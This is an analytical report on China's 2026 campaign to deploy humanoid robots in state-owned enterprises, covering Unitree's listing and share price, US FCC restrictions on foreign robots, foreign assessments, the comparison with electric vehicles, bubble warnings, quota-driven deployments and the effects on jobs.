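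Jiang Han, an analyst at the consultancy Pangoal, went further and told Cheng that robots could now operate autonomously in complex, changing environments as part of everyday business. But in July, reporters from the Chinese business publication LatePost watched a robot at a bearing factory take 70 seconds to move one bearing from a tray to a nearby bin. They concluded that it would be unfit for factory use even at ten times the speed. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) includes a translation of parts of their article. In the article, an investment banker also describes a robot that had not finished folding a towel after 15 minutes, built by a company valued at more than 20 billion yuan. LatePost may have picked bad examples, just as companies pick good ones, but the examples show how much performance varies between makers.

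Factory managers and other customers said much less in public. Most reports on the notice quote people who make or study robots, although the campaign depends on whether customers think the robots are worth keeping.

### Fundraising and Unitree's listing

A clear share-price reaction to the notice is hard to find. Robot shares in Hong Kong rose on 8 June, when UBTech gained about 7 per cent and the industrial-robot maker Estun about 13 per cent, according to uSMART's *Hong Kong Robot Stocks Surge as Physical AI Gains Momentum*. But the notice became public only the next morning, so the rally had other causes unless some investors knew about the notice in advance.

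Later in June, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, having started the year at 14,000. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* reports that the bank's analyst Sheng Zhong cited commercial verification, policy support and feedback from suppliers. The bank counts only sales to outside customers, and excludes prototypes, robots for a company's own use and trials before an order. Many of the campaign's robots could therefore appear in MIIT's output figures but not in Morgan Stanley's shipments, which may explain part of the gap between the bank's 50,000 and the 100,000 that MIIT expects.

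The bank also expects the market to grow from 2 billion dollars in 2026 to 15 billion in 2030, when it forecasts 446,000 shipments. This implies that the average price per robot will fall by only about 16 per cent, from about 40,000 dollars to 34,000. Morgan Stanley apparently expects growth to come from robots becoming more useful rather than much cheaper.

Private investors had put large sums into the industry before the campaign began. China's National Data Administration counted 744 investment deals in embodied intelligence and robotics by the end of 2025, worth 73.5 billion yuan in total. Investors made another 207 robotics deals between January and 20 March 2026, more than two a day, according to data from the research firm IT Juzi in GMT Eight's *Half The Investment Community Owes Thanks To Unitree* (2026). By August, LatePost counted seven Chinese robotics companies with valuations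 above 20 billion yuan, some of them only a few years old.

Unitree was the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. The Shanghai exchange accepted its application on 20 March and approved it on 1 June. The 73-day review was a record, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The campaign can't explain the approval, which came before the notice was public, though both reflect the same official favour. Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026) reported that Unitree raised 6.1 billion yuan, above its target of 4.2 billion. Almost 9.8 million accounts applied for shares, according to Liu and Zhang's *Unitree's shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China's hard-tech path* (2026).

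The table shows Unitree's share price from its first day of trading on 19 August. The first-day prices come from Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026), and the next day's come from Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026). The price a week after the debut comes from Ma's *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (2026), and the October prices come from Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026).

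| Date in 2026 | Share price, yuan | Multiple of the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 150.80 | 1.0 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 7.3 |
| 19 August, close | 845 | 5.6 |
| 20 August, close | 687 | 4.6 |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 | 3.9 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 2.7 |
| 29 October, midday | 666 | 4.4 |

At the close of its first day of trading, Unitree was worth about 342 billion yuan, or 200 times its 2025 revenue of 1.7 billion. New shares in China had gained an average of 279 per cent on their first day in 2026, according to Reuters figures in humanoid.guide's *Unitree shares surge in Shanghai humanoid robotics debut*. Unitree's gained 460 per cent, but the company had sold only a tenth of its shares, and a small supply can push a price up quickly.

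Unitree's third-quarter revenue rose 70 per cent on a year earlier to 665 million yuan, but its net profit fell 17 per cent. Research and development spending rose 250 per cent to 127 million yuan, nearly as much as the 145 million it spent in all of 2025. The company allocated 2 billion yuan from its listing to AI models for robots, nearly half of what it had originally planned to raise. On 26 October its shares still cost 465 times its annual earnings, compared with an average of 38.5 for makers of general equipment.

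The listing is weak evidence of demand from factories, because Unitree sells little to them. LatePost reported that research brought in more than 70 per cent of Unitree's revenue in 2025, while industrial uses brought in less than 10 per cent. Half of the industrial revenue came from robots for corporate tours, leaving less than 85 million yuan from all other industrial work. Unitree warned investors that demand was uncertain and that slow commercialisation could hurt its earnings and share price.

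### Foreign responses to the notice

Trivium China gave the campaign one of its most favourable foreign reviews. It said that robots need experience in real workplaces to become reliable, but few customers want to be the first to try an unreliable robot. State-owned companies can solve this problem by accepting robots that a private company would reject. The makers then use what they learn to improve their machines, and private customers follow. Trivium thought that this process could give China a lead that foreign competitors would find hard to close, as it had with electric cars.

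The argument is sound about the early customers, but the deadlock was never complete. CATL and Longcheer, both private companies, let robots onto their production lines before June. Battery and electronics makers have large factories, engineers on site and, in CATL's case, shares in the robot suppliers. The campaign could make more difference at sites such as substations and refineries, where accidents can do more damage and which are mostly run by state-owned companies.

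The last step, winning private customers, is the least certain. State customers can give the makers time and data, but private customers will buy only if the robots become good enough to pay for themselves.

No government in the United States, Europe, Japan or South Korea appears to have responded publicly to the notice. That is understandable, since the notice is an administrative letter about workplaces inside China and sets no export target. Foreign governments had more reason to respond to the robots themselves.

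### American restrictions and American suppliers

The United States took the most drastic step. On 28 July 2026 its communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on a list of equipment it considers a security risk. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. New models in this category generally can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. American security agencies argued that such robots could collect data on Americans, that attackers could control them remotely, and that dependence on foreign suppliers was itself a danger.

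The ban has large gaps. Shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised, owners can keep using their robots, and the Department of War can exempt a device it considers safe. The ban also doesn't cover purchases by the federal government. Congress may close part of that last gap. The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) describes both measures.

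The FCC's rule applies to robots from every foreign country, so it could also keep out new Japanese, South Korean and European models. But lawyers at Morrison Foerster write in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) that most people understand China to be the target.

American robot makers welcomed the FCC's ban. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics praised the agency for "bold leadership", and Evan Beard, who runs Standard Bots, said that subsidised foreign robots would not be allowed to dominate the American market as foreign products had in solar power. Both companies would gain directly from weaker Chinese competition, and their statements appear in the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), which contains only supportive comments. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who does not sell robots, also thought the ban could help American robotics, as an earlier decision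 had helped American drone makers. Ding, who studies how AI spreads through economies, called the ban counterproductive.

Nvidia has a different interest, because Chinese robot makers are its customers. On 1 June, a week before the notice became public, it announced a research robot that combines Unitree's H2 humanoid with a computer and software from Nvidia and hands from a Singaporean company. Nvidia planned to sell it to researchers at institutions such as Stanford University, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). Under the FCC's rules, American sales could depend on whether the robot was authorised before 28 July.

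The American measures do not stop Chinese factories from using Chinese robots. The measures matter more for the period after the campaign, when makers that have expanded to serve the domestic market may want to export.

### Responses in Europe and Asia

MERICS wrote the most thorough European assessment, but finished it before the notice came out. It credits China with a large market, state support and cheap hardware, and sees weaknesses in software, some high-end components, precision and cost. Chinese companies supplied 57 per cent of the industrial robots sold in China in 2024, overtaking foreign suppliers for the first time. European and Japanese companies such as ABB and FANUC still dominate the expensive end of the industrial-robot market.

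MERICS worries that Germany and Japan could become suppliers of parts for Chinese robots, which would make the cars and machines that German and Japanese factories used to sell. Chinese companies might later replace those parts with Chinese ones. MERICS therefore advises European companies to watch the supply chain closely, but it doesn't think Europe has lost the race, since Europe has a strong industrial base and young companies of its own.

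Japanese and South Korean companies have mixed interests. Japan's THK and NSK sell precision screws to Chinese humanoid makers, so they gain from rising output until Chinese suppliers can match them. South Korea's Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics, so it benefits from the American ban, but the ban would also cover any new humanoid it built in Korea.

Other analysts either worried that China would succeed or doubted that it would. In *'China shock 3.0' is coming. And it'll be AI-powered robots*, Greeven (2026) predicted that robots would be China's next big export success because the country leads in manufacturing, has the world's largest training ground and offers the leading open-source AI models. In *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, Li (2026) wrote that mass production had exceeded proven demand. The two views are compatible, since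 an industry that makes more than it can sell at home has a strong reason to export.

### Can humanoids repeat the rise of electric cars?

Trivium's comparison with electric cars is popular in China too. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has said that robotics is where electric cars were a decade ago. MERICS sees the same parallel, noting that Tesla faced many state-backed Chinese competitors that learned to build cheap cars and gradually caught up in technology. The comparison fits the supply of robots quite well, but it fits demand much less well.

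Humanoid robots share many parts with electric cars, which helps to keep prices down. MERICS lists Unitree's G1 at about 11,650 euros, compared with about 25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and more than 120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The comparison exaggerates the Chinese advantage because the G1 is only about the height of a child, but Chinese companies do lead on cost. Their position is weaker in one respect than it was in electric cars. China made its own car batteries, the most expensive component, but it still relies on Nvidia for much of the computing in robots.

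Central state-owned enterprises could also give robot makers steady orders and experience, as Chinese cities did for electric vehicle makers by buying electric buses and taxis when few private drivers wanted an electric car. But a factory that accepts a humanoid to please the central government may get a machine that needs an engineer beside it, whereas cities that bought electric buses for that reason got vehicles that carried passengers from the first day, even if they cost too much and needed charging at inconvenient times.

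The most important difference between humanoids and electric cars is that humanoids still have to show that they can do the job. Electric cars replaced a product that people already knew how to use, and their main problems were price, range and charging, which larger production and more charging stations could solve. By July 2026, electric and plug-in hybrid cars had passed 60 per cent of new-car sales in China for the first time, according to China Electronics News (2026). Making more humanoids will help them learn tasks such as plugging in a cable only if the extra robots also produce useful data.

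Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, told Global Times that humanoids struggled to beat industrial robots in factories, robot vacuum cleaners in homes and specialised companion robots in emotional support. Although he advises the ministry that runs the campaign, Pan was cautious about its prospects and thought that a real boom could come next year or in ten years.

MERICS cites an estimate by Guotai Securities that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's labour cost at 80,000 yuan a year. This assumes that the robot does all of the worker's job. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At half efficiency, a robot working one shift a day would be worth only 80,000 yuan and would need to work two shifts to be worth 160,000. Maintenance and supervision would reduce both figures.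 Some new models already cost less than 160,000 yuan, so efficiency may soon be a bigger obstacle than price.

The comparison with electric vehicles is hardest to test for exports. China exported 553,000 electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in July 2026. There is no similar figure for humanoids, and the available statistics on robot exports mostly cover other machines. In the first quarter of 2026, cleaning robots made up 68.5 per cent of the exports that Chinese customs classed as robots. Industrial-robot exports rose 42 per cent in that quarter but 18.6 per cent over the first half of the year. If both figures cover the same products, exports grew by only about 2 per cent in the second quarter. That doesn't look like the start of an export shock, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

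Trade barriers may also come sooner than they did for cars. According to a summary on UDLAP Observatorio Global, a Mexican university's website, the Chatham House analyst James Kynge argues that other countries may restrict Chinese robots to avoid depending on them. The United States did so before Chinese humanoids had won a large market there.

The comparison would be much stronger if robots could do unfamiliar work. Wang Xingxing says the industry's "ChatGPT moment" will come when a robot can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80 per cent of the tasks it is given, which he expects in two to three years. But a factory that needs a 99 per cent success rate would still have to train the robot for each job, so even this breakthrough might help more in homes and shops than on a production line.

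### The bubble warning

The best-known criticism of the industry came from the Chinese government. On 27 November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic-planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reported that Li wanted to stop these products from flooding the market and leaving less room for real research. Goldman Sachs had recently warned that companies were expanding production without actual orders, according to AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025).

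The agency did not want the industry to shrink. Li promised more training and testing facilities and clearer rules for entering and leaving the market. UBTech's shares rose more than 4 per cent the next day, perhaps because investors expected weaker competitors to close. In May 2026, Li said the agency wanted robots to enter factories, shops and homes, 第一财经 reported. In late August, a week after Unitree's debut, the agency issued another warning. It told local governments to build on their own resources and industrial strengths rather than rush blindly into robotics, according to MLex's *China cautions local governments against indiscriminate robotics investment* (2026).

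That advice is somewhat at odds with the campaign, which sets the same minimum number of scenarios for all ten local governments, whatever their strengths. A province with few suitable factories might find it hard to follow the planning agency's advice and still fill its quota.

Supporters of the campaign argue that it will shrink the bubble. A commentary in 经济日报, *人形机器人产业迈入“实习期”*, predicted that training in real workplaces would show which technology is reliable, eliminate "false demand" and "false innovation", and direct resources to stronger companies. The argument is good in principle, because a workplace is a harder test than a trade fair, but it depends on failed projects losing their funding. If provinces report only their best projects and keep supporting the rest, weak companies could survive longer than they would have without the campaign.

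Observers disagreed about what the fall in Unitree's share price meant. Dina (2026), in *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%*, reported a loss of 30 billion dollars from the peak by 25 August and cited a Reuters report of growing bubble fears in China. Analysts quoted by Global Times called the fall a normal correction. Both can be right, since shares can be far overpriced in an industry that eventually succeeds. Kynge (2026), in *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, expects the worries to last until humanoids have their breakthrough.

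LatePost's reporting is better evidence of weak demand than the share price. One data-collection facility had bought robots for 80 million yuan, but resold some to schools in early 2026 because it was taking too long to recover the cost. Li Yuanqing, joint head of a robotics company, joked that any maker could sell at least 500 robots because 500 competitors would each buy one for research. Sales between robot companies look like growth, but they don't add customers who need robots for work.

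### Robots deployed to meet quotas

A state-owned company that has to find ten scenarios may accept robots it doesn't need. LatePost found a related problem in local state-owned companies before the campaign could have had much effect. In a common arrangement, such a company buys shares in a robot maker, sets up a joint venture with it to run a data-collection facility, and then buys the maker's robots for the facility. These purchases raise the robot maker's revenue, which makes the state-owned company's shares in it more valuable.

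One robot maker's prospectus showed that four of its five largest customers were local governments or organisations connected with the state. LatePost also understood that auditors had made another company exclude some revenue from its listing documents because the revenue appeared to come from related parties. These cases don't involve the central state-owned enterprises in the campaign, and private customers such as CATL can have a similar conflict of interest.

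Quotas can be useful at the start, when every customer would rather let someone else go first. The validation tests should catch some token deployments, but the site's owner sets and grades the tests. Zhu Minghao's proposal that customers share in the gains would give them a reason to make the project work, but customers who also own shares in the robot maker would have another reason to report success.

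Outsiders could check for token deployments fairly easily if the agencies published the right information. If a company keeps a robot after the campaign, pays for it from its ordinary budget and orders more, the robot is probably useful. Repeat orders from private companies that own no shares in the supplier would be the best evidence, because those companies had no quota to meet.

### Lost jobs and an ageing workforce

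The usual justification for using more robots is China's ageing, shrinking workforce and rising labour costs. Officials also avoid presenting robots as replacements for people. In an August 2025 document, the planning agency asked the public to think of AI as "empowerment" rather than "substitution". Fu Jiuling, an official at the agency, said in April 2026 that intelligent machines were meant to improve efficiency, not simply to replace workers, according to GMT Eight's *Intelligence is not simply replacing people* (2026).

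MERICS is not convinced, citing estimates that robots could replace at least 70 per cent of China's manufacturing jobs and several studies that forecast AI will destroy jobs in China much faster than it creates them. The country's nearly 300 million migrant workers are especially exposed, because many have insecure jobs and little social protection. Youth unemployment is around 17 per cent, so a labour shortage in some factories doesn't mean that everyone who loses a job will find another.

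The 70 per cent figure describes what might become technically possible, which is far beyond what humanoids can do now. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say that the machines still struggle when a task needs intuition or departs from the routine. Even if 10,000 robots each replaced two workers, the 20,000 jobs lost would equal less than 0.01 per cent of the number of migrant workers. At the same rate, the shipments Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2030 could replace about 890,000 workers, or 0.3 per cent. Losses on that scale would be a national problem only if they continued for many years, but they could become a serious problem much sooner in towns that depend on a few factories.

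An ageing workforce justifies using robots in some of the campaign's jobs more than in others. If a factory can't replace an electrician who retires, a robot may keep the line running without putting anyone out of work. If a robot replaces a 45-year-old migrant worker, the national labour shortage helps that worker only if another employer nearby is hiring. The planning form has no column for the workers affected, so it records both cases the same way.

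Robots also create some jobs, but these may pay less than the jobs robots replace. In May, 第一财经 reported on a mother of two in a small city who earned 3,000 yuan a month teaching robots to do housework. Her annual pay of 36,000 yuan would be less than half the annual labour cost in the Guotai estimate, although that estimate may include costs other than wages. Jobs recording such tasks also tend to be temporary, since a developer needs fewer recordings of a task once its robots can do it.
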